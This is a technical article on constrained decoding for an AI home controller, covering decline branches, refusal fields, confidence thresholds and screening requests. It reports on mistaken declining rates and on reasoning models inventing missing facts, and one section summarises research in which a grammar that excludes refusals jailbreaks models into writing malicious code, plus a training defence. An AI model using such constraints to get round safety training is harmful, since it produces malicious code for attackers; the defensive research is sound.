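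In the whitelist method, a language model writes freely and a program checks the finished text against a list of commands. If the home controller's model writes "I can't tell whether the door is locked", the text isn't on the list, so the program leaves the lock alone. The drawback is that the program also ignores "Lock the door." because the listed command is LOCK_DOOR.

### Adding the option to a schema

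OpenAI advises developers to tell the model in the prompt what to return when the input can't lead to a valid response, such as empty values or a set sentence. This works only if the schema permits that output. The home controller's schema has one enum of four commands, so it permits neither.

The smallest change is to add a fifth value, NONE, to the enum. The prompt also has to explain NONE, because the mask gives the model no information about the grammar. Without that explanation, NONE can be in the grammar and have almost no effect. For "Did I lock the door?", the four commands had a combined probability of 0.02 (all numbers here are invented). If the prompt doesn't mention NONE, the model might give it a probability of 0.001, and its share after the mask would be 0.001 / 0.021, or about 5%. If the prompt explains when to use NONE and the model gives it 0.18, its share would be 0.18 /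 0.20, or 90%.

When a schema has many fields, a developer can let each one be null, JSON's value for "nothing here". OpenAI's 2024 announcement includes a schema for extracting tasks from meeting notes, in which the due date and the person responsible can each be null if the notes don't specify them. Null can be ambiguous, because a task with no deadline and a task whose deadline nobody wrote down would both have a null due date. In a medical record, "not recorded" is a safer value than null for a penicillin allergy, since a program might display null as a blank that a doctor reads as "no".

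Null can also be missing from the permitted set by accident. One of OpenAI's examples describes a temperature unit as a string or null, but its enum contains only "F" and "C". Under the JSON Schema standard, an enum excludes every value it doesn't list, including null. A developer should therefore add null to the enum and test that the model can return it. Anthropic's service allows at most 16 fields per request to have a choice of types, such as string or null, because these choices make the grammar much slower to compile. A form with 40 such fields would need another solution, such as a "not stated" value in each enum.

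A status field records whether the request fits, separately from the command. It should come before the command, so that the model decides whether to decline before it has picked anything. But if the command field is still required and still has only four values, a declining model has to produce something like this:

```
{ "status": "declined", "command": "LOCK_DOOR" }
```

If the model must fill in the command field even when its status is "declined", a program that reads only the command will still lock the door. The developer can prevent this by permitting null in the command field, but the model could still combine "declined" with a command, or "ok" with null.

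A separate error branch rules out both combinations. The schema offers two kinds of object, one with a command and one with a reason for declining, and every output must be one or the other. JSON schemas express this choice with the keyword anyOf. OpenAI requires the top level of a schema to be an ordinary object and doesn't accept anyOf there, so the choice has to go one level down, here in a field called "result":

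```
{ "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "result": {
      "anyOf": [
        { "type": "object",
          "properties": {
            "kind": { "type": "string", "enum": ["decline"] },
            "reason": { "type": "string",
                        "enum": ["QUESTION", "UNSUPPORTED", "UNCLEAR"] } },
          "required": ["kind", "reason"],
          "additionalProperties": false },
        { "type": "object",
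          "properties": {
            "kind": { "type": "string", "enum": ["command"] },
            "command": { "type": "string",
                         "enum": ["LOCK_DOOR", "UNLOCK_DOOR",
                                  "HEAT_ON", "HEAT_OFF"] } },
          "required": ["kind", "command"],
          "additionalProperties": false } ] } },
  "required": ["result"],
  "additionalProperties": false }
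```

The mask makes every output begin with `{"result": {"kind": "`, and the model then has to choose between "decline" and "command". After "decline", the grammar permits only the three reasons. A right response to "Did I lock the door?" now exists:

```
{ "result": { "kind": "decline", "reason": "QUESTION" } }
```

The reasons are useful because the app can respond differently to each. For QUESTION, it can show the door sensor's reading. For UNSUPPORTED, it can list what the controller does, and for UNCLEAR, it can ask the resident to repeat the request, much as Voice Command could ask about Bob. The developer writes these messages in advance. A free-text reason would be more informative, but it would let the model write any sentence, which the enum is meant to prevent.

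### Do models decline when they should?

The best current evidence comes from decision models, a new type of model that returns a probability for each choice on a list instead of writing text. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, Munot (2026) tested three: Jev from TypeSafe AI, d1 from Liquid AI, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna Decisions. He gave them lists with no correct choice, both with and without a "none of the above" option. Without that option, Jev and d1 picked a wrong choice from every list. The table shows how often each model picked "none of the above" when it was available.

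| Choices on the list | Jev (%) | Liquid d1 (%) | GPT-6 Luna Decisions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated tools | 95 | 98 | 93 |
| Unrelated passages | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Related passages | 84 | 88 | 79 |
| Legal articles | 37 | 7 | 17 |

The models nearly always declined when the choices had nothing to do with the request. They declined less reliably when the choices were passages on the right subject that didn't support an answer. In the legal test, the models read the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and had to say which of ten articles had been violated. The right answer was none, but they usually named one. Some of these errors may be errors of legal judgement, because everyone who brings a case to the court claims a violation and the model has to work out that the claim failed.

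Most of the requests that the home controller should reject, such as one to lock the car, will closely resemble requests it can carry out, so a test that uses only irrelevant requests would make its reject option look better than it is.

Models that write text show a similar weakness. *None of the Others* (2025) changed multiple-choice tests so that the right answer was "none of the other options". Accuracy fell by 10% to 92.5%, depending on the model and the test. GPT-3.5 Turbo was among the worst affected, while DeepSeek-R1-70B and o3-mini, which reason before they answer, lost the least. This suggests that a model should be able to reason before it decides whether anything on the list fits.

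Newer models do better but still miss many cases. *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) reports that, on questions without a valid option, GPT-5-mini abstained 85.6% of the time, GPT-5-nano 81.1%, GPT-4.1-mini 69.0% and GPT-4.1-nano 47.8%. Under a real decoding constraint, the small Qwen3 models in Lee's test correctly declined in at most 63.5% of cases. None of these studies tested the largest current models under a grammar, so a developer who uses one needs to measure how often it correctly declines.

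### How often do models decline by mistake?

A controller that always declined would never produce a forced output, but it would be useless. Evidence on unnecessary declining is scarcer, and Munot's tests give only a rough upper limit. He gave the decision models lists of ten tools that contained one right tool and ended with "None". They picked the right tool in 67% to 80% of cases, depending on the model and the tool's position. They therefore wrongly chose "None" in at most 20% to 33% of cases, and probably in fewer, since some of the errors must have been wrong tools.

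GPT-6 Luna Decisions can also refuse to answer, without giving a reason. It refused 5.3% of lists of five copies of a correct choice, where any answer would have been right. It refused 46% of the lists of unrelated choices, which is more reasonable, although about a third of those lists offered "none of the above".

Even a low rate of mistaken declining can be a nuisance, because most requests to a working product match a command. Suppose residents make 2,000 requests, 100 of which match no command. If the controller declines 85% of those and 5% of the rest, it correctly declines 85 requests and wrongly declines 95. More than half of the requests it declines are therefore ones it could have carried out. The developer will hear about those 95 and may weaken the reject option, which would raise the number of forced outputs above the current 15.

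A developer should measure both errors on the same set of realistic requests. *None of the Above, Less of the Right* (2025) tests language models on questions where "none of the above" is the right answer and on questions where it is a wrong one. The developer of the home controller can do the same by running each request once with the matching command on the list and once without it.

### Refusals that fall outside the grammar

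A refusal is a model's statement that, for safety reasons, it will not carry out a request. Models usually learn to refuse in ordinary sentences, which a grammar for commands or JSON typically does not permit, so the mask gives every refusal a probability of zero.

OpenAI returns refusals in a separate field from the restricted output. A normal response contains JSON that matches the schema, while a refusal puts a message for the user in a field called "refusal". In the sample response that OpenAI published in 2024, the message is "I'm sorry, I cannot assist with that request." The sample also gives "stop" as the reason generation ended, the same value as for a completed answer, so a program that checks only whether generation ended normally will miss the refusal and look for a command that isn't there.

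In Anthropic's service, a refusal takes precedence over the schema. The response then has the stop reason "refusal", and its text may not match the schema. The web request still returns code 200, which normally signals success, and the customer pays for the tokens. As with OpenAI's service, the program has to check for a refusal before it reads the output. If a home controller finds one, it should leave the lock and the boiler as they are.

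The system still needs an error branch alongside these channels. The question "Did I lock the door?" is harmless, so the model has no safety reason to refuse it, but without an error branch it will still have to issue a command.

Anthropic also warns that a schema can cause a refusal if it includes a field for the model's thinking or step-by-step reasoning, and recommends asking for a short explanation instead. This complicates the advice to put a "reasoning" field before the answer. On Anthropic's service, a developer can turn on the model's thinking mode rather than add such a field, because the grammar doesn't apply to the thinking.

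Developers who run their own decoding engine have to give the model a way to decline themselves. For the home controller, they could add REFUSED to the list of reasons in the decline branch and explain to the model in the prompt when to use it.

### Training models to stay harmless inside a grammar

Zhang, Lu and Li (2026) report in *Grammar-Constrained Decoding Can Jailbreak LLMs into Generating Malicious Code* that a grammar with no room for a refusal can weaken a model's safety training. The company that trains a model doesn't write its customers' grammars, so it can't rely on those grammars to include a way to decline. The researchers' defence, CodeShield, instead trains the model to produce something harmless in whatever format the grammar allows, which was program code in their tests.

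CodeShield uses direct preference optimisation, a training method that takes pairs of responses to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. For each of 2,000 harmful coding requests, the pairs teach the model this order of preference:

refusal > harmless code > harmful code

A model should refuse if it can write freely, but if the grammar excludes refusals, the best remaining response is harmless code. The researchers picked the harmless programs at random from a public collection, so the code is unrelated to the request. They used five different programs for each request to keep the models from learning a single stock response, which an attacker could block more easily. They also trained the models on 40,000 ordinary coding tasks to preserve their general ability.

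The table compares CodeShield with training that used the same harmful requests but taught only refusals written as sentences. It shows how often models gave harmful responses when a grammar permitted only code, averaged over two test sets with 502 harmful requests in total, and how many ordinary programming tasks the models solved at the first attempt.

| Model | Harmful, trained only to refuse (%) | Harmful, CodeShield (%) | Tasks solved, original model (%) | Tasks solved, CodeShield (%) |
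|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 77.4 | 5.6 | 68.6 | 66.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 45.5 | 5.6 | 49.3 | 51.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 46.6 | 7.9 | 53.7 | 46.9 |

CodeShield greatly reduced harmful responses under the grammar for all three models. It also did better than refusal training when the models could write freely, though Qwen2.5-7B still gave harmful responses to 22.6% of requests in that setting. Against an attacker who adapted to the defence, the rates of harmful responses on the separate test sets ranged from 4.4% to 12.6%.

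Llama 3 8B lost almost seven percentage points on ordinary coding, though Zhang and colleagues call the effect acceptable. Qwen2.5-7B's score rose, which the researchers attribute to the extra coding tasks, and those tasks probably offset part of the loss in the other models too. The tests of ordinary use contained only standard programming problems, so they don't measure how often a trained model gives unrelated code to someone whose legitimate request looks harmful, such as a security tester.

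Another language model judged whether each response was harmful. It agreed with human judgements on 87 of 100 sampled responses, which is accurate enough to distinguish a rate of 77% from one of 6%, but not 6% from 8%. All three models are also small by current standards.

The unrelated program that CodeShield produces is itself a forced output. This does little damage when the request was harmful, but the approach works only if the grammar allows a harmless output. Programming languages always do, but a short list of commands may not. If someone tells the home controller to turn the heating off so that the pipes freeze, a model limited to the four commands can avoid HEAT_OFF only by turning the heating on or operating the lock. With REFUSED in the decline branch, the model can leave both the heating and the lock as they are.

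## How can a poor fit be detected before the output is used?

Models that can decline often still pick a command, especially when the request resembles one they can carry out. Software outside the grammar can catch some of these cases by estimating how well an output fits the input and blocking it if the estimate falls below a threshold the developer has set.

### When is it cheaper to decline?

Chow worked out the best rule for this decision in 1970. Suppose a right answer costs nothing, a wrong answer costs E, and declining costs R. If the output is right with probability p, answering costs (1 − p) × E on average, while declining always costs R. Answering is cheaper when

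(1 − p) × E < R, which means p > 1 − R/E

If a wrong command is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary "Sorry, I can't do that", then E = 20, R = 1 and the threshold is 0.95. Chow's rule applies the penalty R even when no command fits and declining is right. Removing the penalty in those cases would raise the threshold to at most about 0.952.

Each command can have its own threshold. If the penalty for turning the heating on by mistake is 2, the controller needs only p > 0.5, but if the penalty for unlocking the door by mistake is 1,000, it needs p > 0.999. The penalty for declining can also vary, and *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) writes it as a function of the input. For example, the penalty for ignoring "Let me in" is higher when a child is standing in the snow.

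A detector only has to determine whether p is above the threshold, not its exact value. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that with a threshold of 0.8, it makes no difference whether p is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

As the confidence threshold rises, each additional rejection prevents fewer errors. Chow showed that the slope of the trade-off between errors and rejections depends directly on the threshold. *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) gives the derivation. At a threshold of 0.5, borderline outputs are wrong half the time, so it takes two more rejections to prevent one error. At 0.95 it takes 20, and at 0.999 it takes 1,000.

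The rule is optimal only if p is accurate. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says the probabilities cannot be known exactly in practice, and *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) cites research in which the rule performed badly when the probability estimates were poor.

### Why confidence after the mask is the wrong measure

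A command is right only if some permitted command fits the request and this is the one that fits. The probability that it is right is therefore a product:

p = P(some command fits) × P(this command is right, given that some command fits)

The masked probability can at best estimate the second factor. Suppose a resident asks "Is the front door locked yet?" and the model gives LOCK_DOOR a probability of 0.0194 and the other three commands a combined 0.0006. Masking raises the probability of LOCK_DOOR to 0.97, which is above the threshold of 0.95, so the controller locks the door even though p is zero.

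Masked probabilities are also too high when the list contains a right output. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) compared several measures of confidence on five classification datasets. The table gives averages for nine open models. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

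| Source of confidence | Accuracy (%) | AUROC | Calibration error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masked probability of the label | 72.3 | 0.763 | 22.3 |
| Model judges its own answer true or false | 72.4 | 0.741 | 22.7 |
| Model states a percentage after the label | 72.2 | 0.658 | 21.2 |
| Model picks from five phrases after the label | 72.3 | 0.636 | 15.0 |
| Agreement among ten sampled labels | 72.4 | 0.569 | 25.4 |

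The masked probability is best at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but its values are far too high. Its calibration error is 22.3 points, not much better than the 27.7 points for a program that always reported 100% confidence. If all 22.3 points are overconfidence, the masked probability averaged about 95% while only 72% of the labels were right. A developer shouldn't apply Chow's 0.95 threshold directly to such a score, but can use a few hundred labelled requests to look for the score above which at least 95% of outputs were right.

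Every text in the five datasets had a correct label, even if that label was "out of scope" or "not enough info", so these results don't cover inputs whose correct answer is outside the grammar.

Some models' scores are even less informative. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) found in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that many models trained to follow instructions, though not Mistral's, put nearly all their probability on one label, whether it is right or wrong. When right and wrong answers all score close to 100%, no threshold can separate them. Among reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more informative probabilities, while gpt-oss and Magistral did not.

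### What retained probability adds

Retained probability is evidence about the first factor, whether any command fits. In the earlier example, it was 0.02 for "Did I lock the door?" and 0.98 for the garbled message, although the masked probabilities were identical. Multiplying retained probability by masked probability gives the command's original probability. This product would equal Chow's p if the model's probabilities were accurate and every excluded token meant something other than a permitted command. The product for LOCK_DOOR is 0.012 for the question and 0.588 for the garbled message, so the controller declines both.

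*Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (Wiegreffe, Finlayson et al., 2023) gives a test for whether the lost probability could have changed the choice. It could not have done so if it is smaller than the gap between the top two options. In the paper's example, a person wants to submerge themselves in water, and the model gives "whirlpool bath" 0.55 and "puddle" 0.35. Even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", "whirlpool bath" would still rank first. The garbled message passes this test because the mask removes 0.02 and the gap is 0.294. The question fails because the mask removes 0.98 and the gap is 0.006. Passing shows only that the ranking is stable, and LOCK_DOOR still has only a 60% share for the garbled message.

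A proof by Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, shows why a low retained probability is hard to interpret. They multiply the retained probabilities at every step on the way to the right answer and call the product Z*. Under the mask, the chance of sampling the right answer is

P_masked(right answer) = P(right answer) / Z*

Since Z*, the retained probability, is never above 1, masking can't lower the chance of the right answer, and it helps more when Z* is smaller. But the proof assumes that the mask permits the right answer. If it doesn't, every output will be wrong. A low Z* can therefore mean either that the mask is helping a lot or that it has excluded the right answer.

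Software should measure retained probability at the first token, which in JSON is the opening bracket. Lee recorded only the most probable first tokens and added up the probabilities of those that the list of tool names would exclude. The sum is a lower limit on the lost probability because it omits less likely tokens. Lee also counted each tool name with and without a leading space, since a tokeniser may encode the two differently.

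### When the model merely prefers other words

When a resident says "Lock the door, please," a model trained as a chat assistant might give "Sure" a probability of 0.90, as the start of "Sure, locking the door", and LOCK_DOOR 0.07. If the other commands have 0.001 between them, the retained probability is 0.071. A detector that required a retained probability of at least 0.5 would decline this clear request, even though LOCK_DOOR is correct and has almost 99% of the probability after the mask.

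*Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) described how different wordings of the same idea, such as "computer" and "PC", compete for probability, which is the underlying problem. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) found the same effect with JSON. Models often begin with "Ok" or "The", so the required opening bracket has a very low probability even when the model can solve the task.

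One remedy is to list the commands in the prompt and add a few examples. Wiegreffe and colleagues found that when the prompt included the options and two examples, competing wordings could have changed at most 5% of the choices made by models trained to follow instructions. But putting more probability on the options didn't always improve accuracy, which fell substantially for two older models. Listing the commands may also raise the retained probability for requests that no command fits, because the prompt implies that the model should always name one. After changing the prompt, a developer should therefore measure retained probability both on requests that fit a command and on requests that don't.

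Reddy and colleagues instead have the model write an unrestricted draft, which stays in the context while the decoder produces the restricted output. After a draft such as "Sure, locking the door", LOCK_DOOR is a likely continuation. Drafting raised the average accuracy of six models on four reasoning datasets from 32.9% to 43.5%. The format could express the answer to every problem, so the experiment doesn't show whether retained probability stays low after a draft such as "I can't tell whether the door is locked".

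There is little direct evidence that retained probability can detect a poor fit. Lee's exploratory analysis linked large losses of probability to lower accuracy, but only in three small models. Retained probability also misses near matches, where a wrong output is already likely, as with the PlayStation question and the Nintendo function in the tests by Liu and colleagues.

Signals inside the model may be better. *ELOQ* (2024) trained a small classifier on a language model's internal features to recognise questions that a document doesn't answer, and the classifier did consistently better than asking the model directly. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models represent internally whether a problem is solvable but often fail to abstain. Developers can use such features only if they have access to the model's internals, which commercial services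 don't normally give.

### Screening the input first

A separate classifier can check the request before it reaches the main model and block the request if no command fits. Researchers have tested such classifiers on CLINC150, a 2019 dataset with 150 kinds of request, called intents, from ten areas of everyday life. Its larger version has 5,500 test requests, including 1,000 that are out of scope. Results are comparable only if they include those 1,000, and *Agentic Clustering* (2026) notes that two earlier papers on sorting texts with language models left them out.

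Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, compared three systems on the full test set. The first counts words and word pairs, and the second is RoBERTa, a small language model that they trained on the dataset's 15,250 examples. The third is Claude Haiku 4.5, which received only the list of intents and could answer "out of scope". Their percentages imply roughly these counts:

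| System | Out-of-scope requests accepted (of 1,000) | Valid requests rejected (of 4,500) | Valid requests given a wrong intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 636 | 44 | 375 |
| RoBERTa | 419 | 11 | 169 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 144 | 158 | 328 |

Claude let through about a third as many out-of-scope requests as RoBERTa, but it chose the wrong intent for valid requests almost twice as often. Across both kinds of error, Claude produced 472 wrong actions and RoBERTa produced 588. Out-of-scope requests make up 18% of the test set. If they made up less than about 11% and the error rates stayed the same, RoBERTa would produce fewer wrong actions than Claude.

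A developer could let the language model decide whether a request is in scope and have the trained classifier pick the intent. The small classifier was much faster, taking 2.4 milliseconds per request, compared with a median of 981 for Claude. Rodrigues and Vas therefore also suggest using the classifier first and calling the language model only when the classifier's confidence is low. They tested only one language model, and their experience comes from running a commercial voice service that needs a new list of intents for each customer.

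A short list should make screening easier. *Intent Detection in the Age of LLMs* (2024) varied the number and breadth of the labels and found that language models detected out-of-scope requests less well as the list grew and the labels became broader. A longer list hurt detection more than it hurt accuracy on valid requests. A developer should also describe each command narrowly, for example as "locks the front door" rather than "handles security".

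### NASA's open microphone

A classifier that learns from examples of out-of-scope requests may not recognise new kinds. *Open Microphone Speech Understanding*, by Hieronymus, Aist and Dowding, describes this problem in a robot assistant for the International Space Station. The robot's microphone stayed on, so it also picked up astronauts talking to each other. Their topics and vocabulary change constantly, so a model of the test conversations wouldn't fit real ones. The researchers instead modelled the robot's commands more closely and rejected everything else.

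Each recogniser turned speech into text, and a parser accepted the text only if it had a meaning for the robot. One recogniser used statistics about word sequences, and another used grammar rules with probabilities from training data. The researchers tested them on 3,888 commands and 117 short pieces of ordinary conversation. They first tuned the recognisers to make as few word errors as possible, then raised the rejection threshold and gave the grammar more weight.

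| Recogniser | Conversation accepted as commands, first setting | After stricter rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Word sequences | 57.5% | 8.5% |
| Grammar with probabilities | 67% | about 4% |

Hieronymus and colleagues report that the stricter setting rejected only slightly more valid commands. This is the steep early part of Chow's trade-off, where a few more rejections prevent many errors. But the conversation sample is small, and they mention no separate recordings for choosing the threshold, so the rates may be higher in use. At 4%, a crew speaking 1,000 sentences a day near the robot would still trigger about 40 unwanted commands.

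Some unwanted speech also fits the grammar, such as a command that one astronaut gives another. NASA's systems handled part of this problem by accepting "yes" only after a yes-or-no question. The home controller would have the same problem if someone in a film shouted "Lock the door!", and no measure of fit between command and sentence would detect the error.

### Comparing the command with a free answer

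Another check is to run the model with and without the grammar and compare the results. If the unconstrained answer is "Sure, locking the door", it agrees with LOCK_DOOR. If it is "I can't see the door from here", it agrees with no command, so the controller declines. Unlike retained probability, this check doesn't penalise the model for wording its answer differently from the command.

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, gave six models multiple-choice questions and measured how often the option with the most probable first token differed from the option the model chose in its written answer. On a general knowledge test, the two differed in 51.4% of cases for Llama 2 7B, 13.2% for Llama 2 70B and 9.0% for Mixtral 8x7B. The written answers were more accurate, by 6.1 percentage points for the smallest model. Refusals explained part of the mismatch. Llama 2 7B refused every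 question in a section on moral scenarios, while the first-token method still recorded a choice for each.

Declining to answer after every mismatch would have made the smallest model useless but removed less than a tenth of Mixtral's answers. All six models are old, and the larger ones produced mismatches less often, so current models may do better.

The comparison needs a reliable way to classify the free answer. On opinion questions, Wang and colleagues found that a simple text search identified the chosen option in 55% of cases. A language model trained on 80 labelled answers reached 96%, and 1,000 labelled answers raised this to 99%. For the home controller, the classifier also needs a "no command" category, or it might classify "Yes, the door is locked" as LOCK_DOOR.

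The unconstrained answer can also be wrong. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with over 35,000 unanswerable questions. In one, the model must work out how much of a drug to give a dog from the dose per kilogram, without knowing the dog's weight. Larger models were hardly better at abstaining, and training for reasoning reduced abstention by 24% on average. Reasoning models often invented the missing facts or gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning. A carefully written system prompt helped but didn't solve the problem.

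AbstentionBench required the model to point out the problem unprompted, while the earlier test offered "none of the other options" as a choice. This difference may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that reasoning models coped best when that option was right. The exact rates may not hold today, because the models date from 2024 and early 2025, and another model judged the answers, agreeing with people 88% of the time.

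The free answer has to meet a lower standard for the home controller than for AbstentionBench. If the model answers "Did I lock the door?" with an invented "Yes, you did", the comparison still blocks LOCK_DOOR because the false answer isn't a command. The check fails when the model makes the same mistake in both the free answer and the constrained output. If asked to lock the car, it might write "Sure, locking it now" and then produce LOCK_DOOR.

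Comparing several unconstrained answers can help with harder requests. Müller and colleagues found that agreement among ten reasoned answers was the only well-calibrated measure of the four they tested on long answers. Agreement did worst in Cook and Song's table, probably because their models gave labels without reasoning, and a model that doesn't reason tends to repeat the same label. For a simple request, such as turning on the heating, reasoning ten times would be slow and expensive.

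### Asking the user

The controller can also ask "Do you want me to lock the door?" before it acts. This adds a third choice to Chow's two. Suppose a question costs 0.2, a declined request still costs 1 and a wrong command costs 20. If the resident always answers correctly, a wrong guess ends as a declined request. The average costs are then:

- acting: 20 × (1 − p)
- asking: 0.2 + 1 × (1 − p)
- declining: 1

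Acting has the lowest expected loss when p is above about 0.99, asking when it is between 0.2 and 0.99, and declining when it is below 0.2. When the controller can ask, it acts on its own less often than under Chow's threshold of 0.95, but it also declines far fewer requests.

People sometimes say yes to a confirmation question without listening. If residents approve one wrong command in 20, p must be above about 0.98 for asking about UNLOCK_DOOR, which has an error penalty of 1,000, to be better than declining. A confirmation question therefore doesn't make it safe to offer a dangerous command on a weak guess. It also doesn't help if nobody is there to answer.

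Voice systems have used these three bands for years, but the wording of the message in the lowest band matters. Rolandi, a voice interface designer, warns in Speech Technology's *When You Don't Know When You Don't Know* against telling users that their words are not in the grammar. In one case, the grammar contained only "yes" and "no", the user said "yes", and background noise reduced the confidence to zero. The system could truthfully have replied "Sorry, I didn't catch that", but "You can't say that here" would have been false and confusing.

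### Which method suits which costs?

| Method | Extra cost | Main weakness | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained probability | almost none, if the decoder exposes token probabilities | confuses other wording with poor fit | first check on cheap errors |
| Small input classifier | milliseconds per request, plus labelled examples | new kinds of request | many requests and a stable list |
| Comparison with a free answer | a second generation and a way to read it | the same mistake in both answers | costly errors with nobody to ask |
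| Confirmation question | the user's time | careless approval | rare, dangerous commands |

For HEAT_ON, retained probability may be enough. When a controller locks the door automatically at night, residents may be asleep and unable to answer a question, so the model's unconstrained answer is a better check. It is worth asking residents about UNLOCK_DOOR every time, because mistakes are serious and they use the command only a few times a day. The methods can also run in sequence, with the less demanding ones used to select which requests need a more demanding one.

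### When the inputs change

A threshold holds only for requests like those the developer used to set it. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), confidence based on agreement among repeated answers had a calibration error of 17.6 points on familiar kinds of problem and 30.5 on unfamiliar ones. Extra training lowered these errors to 9.7 and 18.2 points, but the error on unfamiliar problems was still almost twice as large.

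Noise has a similar effect. Rodrigues and Vas added white noise to 120 spoken requests and transcribed them with a speech recogniser. When the noise was as loud as the speech, the word-count classifier's accuracy fell from 92.5% to 80.0%, and Claude's fell from 98.3% to 92.5%. A threshold that works in quiet conditions may be too low in noisy ones.

A trained classifier can become useless when the list of commands changes. Rodrigues and Vas divided the 150 intents between two imaginary apps and trained RoBERTa on the first. It scored 96.8% on that app and 0% on the second, whose labels it couldn't produce. Claude, with each app's list in its prompt, scored about 94% on both.

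Even if the detector's error rates stay the same, a different mix of requests changes the share of accepted requests that are out of scope. Suppose a detector has Claude's error rates on CLINC150, catching 85.6% of out-of-scope requests and wrongly rejecting 3.5% of valid ones. If 5% of all requests are out of scope, fewer than 1% of the accepted ones are. If new residents move in and 30% of their requests are out of scope, that share rises to 6% of their accepted requests. Even if the controller picks the right command for every valid request, the average accepted request then has about a 94% chance of being handled correctly, which is below Chow's threshold of 0.95.

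Developers can detect such changes by recording how often the controller declines and how retained probability is distributed, and by occasionally labelling a new sample of requests. A new version of the model also needs new thresholds, since it may output "Sure" more or less often than the old one.

Very strict thresholds are hard to verify. To show with 95% confidence that at least 99.9% of accepted unlock commands are right, a developer needs about 3,000 of them without a mistake. A family that unlocks its door by voice five times a day would take more than a year and a half to produce that many, and a new model would restart the count. Until then, the controller should request confirmation before it unlocks the door.

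## Can the permitted set express a safety rule, or only a format?

A permitted set can express a safety rule if software can check the rule using the output and the facts available at the time. For example, a developer can enforce "never reset the entry code" by leaving that command off the list. "Never let in a burglar" is much harder to express, because the command UNLOCK_DOOR is the same whoever is outside.

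### From fixed lists to program behaviour

The table lists five kinds of constraint from least to most expressive, each with a rule that it cannot express but the next kind can.

| Constraint | A safety rule it can express | A safety rule it cannot express |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | The controller never resets the entry code | A dose, with any number of decimals, never exceeds 1,000 mg |
| Numeric bound | A dose, with any number of decimals, never exceeds 1,000 mg | A script closes every valve it opens, in reverse order |
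| Context-free syntax | A script closes every valve it opens, in reverse order | A variable in Fahrenheit never sets a target in Celsius |
| Types | A variable in Fahrenheit never sets a target in Celsius | A program never divides by a reading that could be zero |
| Program behaviour | A program never divides by a reading that could be zero | Only a resident can unlock the door |

The valve rule has the same structure as nested brackets, so a context-free grammar can enforce it for a fixed set of valves. The Fahrenheit rule is different because the engine has to store the unit of every variable from the line that declares it, and a program can declare any number of variables. Nagy, Zhou and colleagues (2026) note in *ChopChop* that context-free grammars cannot express type safety and many other rules about a program's meaning.

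Some of these boundaries are less sharp than they appear in the table. A regular expression can also set a numeric bound on whole numbers. For example, `0|[1-9][0-9]{0,2}|1000` permits exactly the whole numbers from 0 to 1000.

Enforcement takes longer further down the table. Looking up a mask for a list took under a microsecond in Xu and Bouyarmane's tests, while checking a program's behaviour can take seconds.

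### A maximum dose

If a hospital uses a model to fill in prescriptions, the schema might cap a single dose at 1,000 mg. OpenAI's service can enforce that limit during generation, but Anthropic's can't, so its mask would permit a dose of 10,000 mg.

Anthropic's Python library converts a schema with unsupported constraints into one that the service accepts, then validates the response. Its Java library rejects such a schema before sending it, so the developer at least learns about the problem.

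Even where the service enforces the limit, the hospital should check the dose separately, because the mask can hide an error. If the model is about to write 5000, the mask permits 500 and then blocks the last zero, leaving a believable dose that nobody chose. Without the mask, a check after generation would have rejected 5000 and alerted a pharmacist. For a dose, it may be safer to leave the limit out of the mask and enforce it in the program that receives the prescription.

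### Rules taken from a web service's specification

Writing constraints by hand is slow, but many web services already publish a machine-readable specification in the OpenAPI format. The specification lists every endpoint (an address combined with a type of request) and the parameters each endpoint accepts. *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* describes a program that converts such specifications into regular expressions for constrained decoding.

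The resulting constraints narrow the choice step by step. Once the model has written the type of request, the engine permits only addresses that accept it. The address then determines the parameters, and each parameter determines the type of its value. The expressions also track which parameters the model has already written, so it cannot repeat one or finish the call while a required one is missing.

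The researchers tested open models on 395 tasks for four services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The models wrote either the whole API call or, when given the correct endpoint, only its arguments. The table shows averages across models.

| | Whole call, free (%) | Whole call, constrained (%) | Arguments only, free (%) | Arguments only, constrained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented endpoint or parameter | 31 | 0 | 39 | 0 |
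| Code runs | 92 | 81 | 98 | 85 |
| Call is correct | 13 | 28 | 26 | 57 |

The first row counts invented endpoints for whole calls and invented parameters for arguments. The averages leave out models that produced no working code. Several models produced working code only with the constraint, so the free and constrained columns don't cover exactly the same models.

Under the constraint, about 53% of the whole calls ran and followed the specification but still didn't do what the task asked. On a smaller set of 28 tasks from real software projects, where the models did better even without the constraint, it raised the number of correct whole calls by 69% and of correct arguments by 18%. The constraint also slowed generation from about 30 tokens per second to 7 to 10, although the researchers had not optimised their engine for speed.

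An API specification lists the requests a service accepts, which may include deleting a project or inviting a stranger to it. Constraints derived from the specification stop a model from inventing requests but permit every harmful request the service accepts. A developer who wants a safety rule has to remove the dangerous endpoints before generating the constraints.

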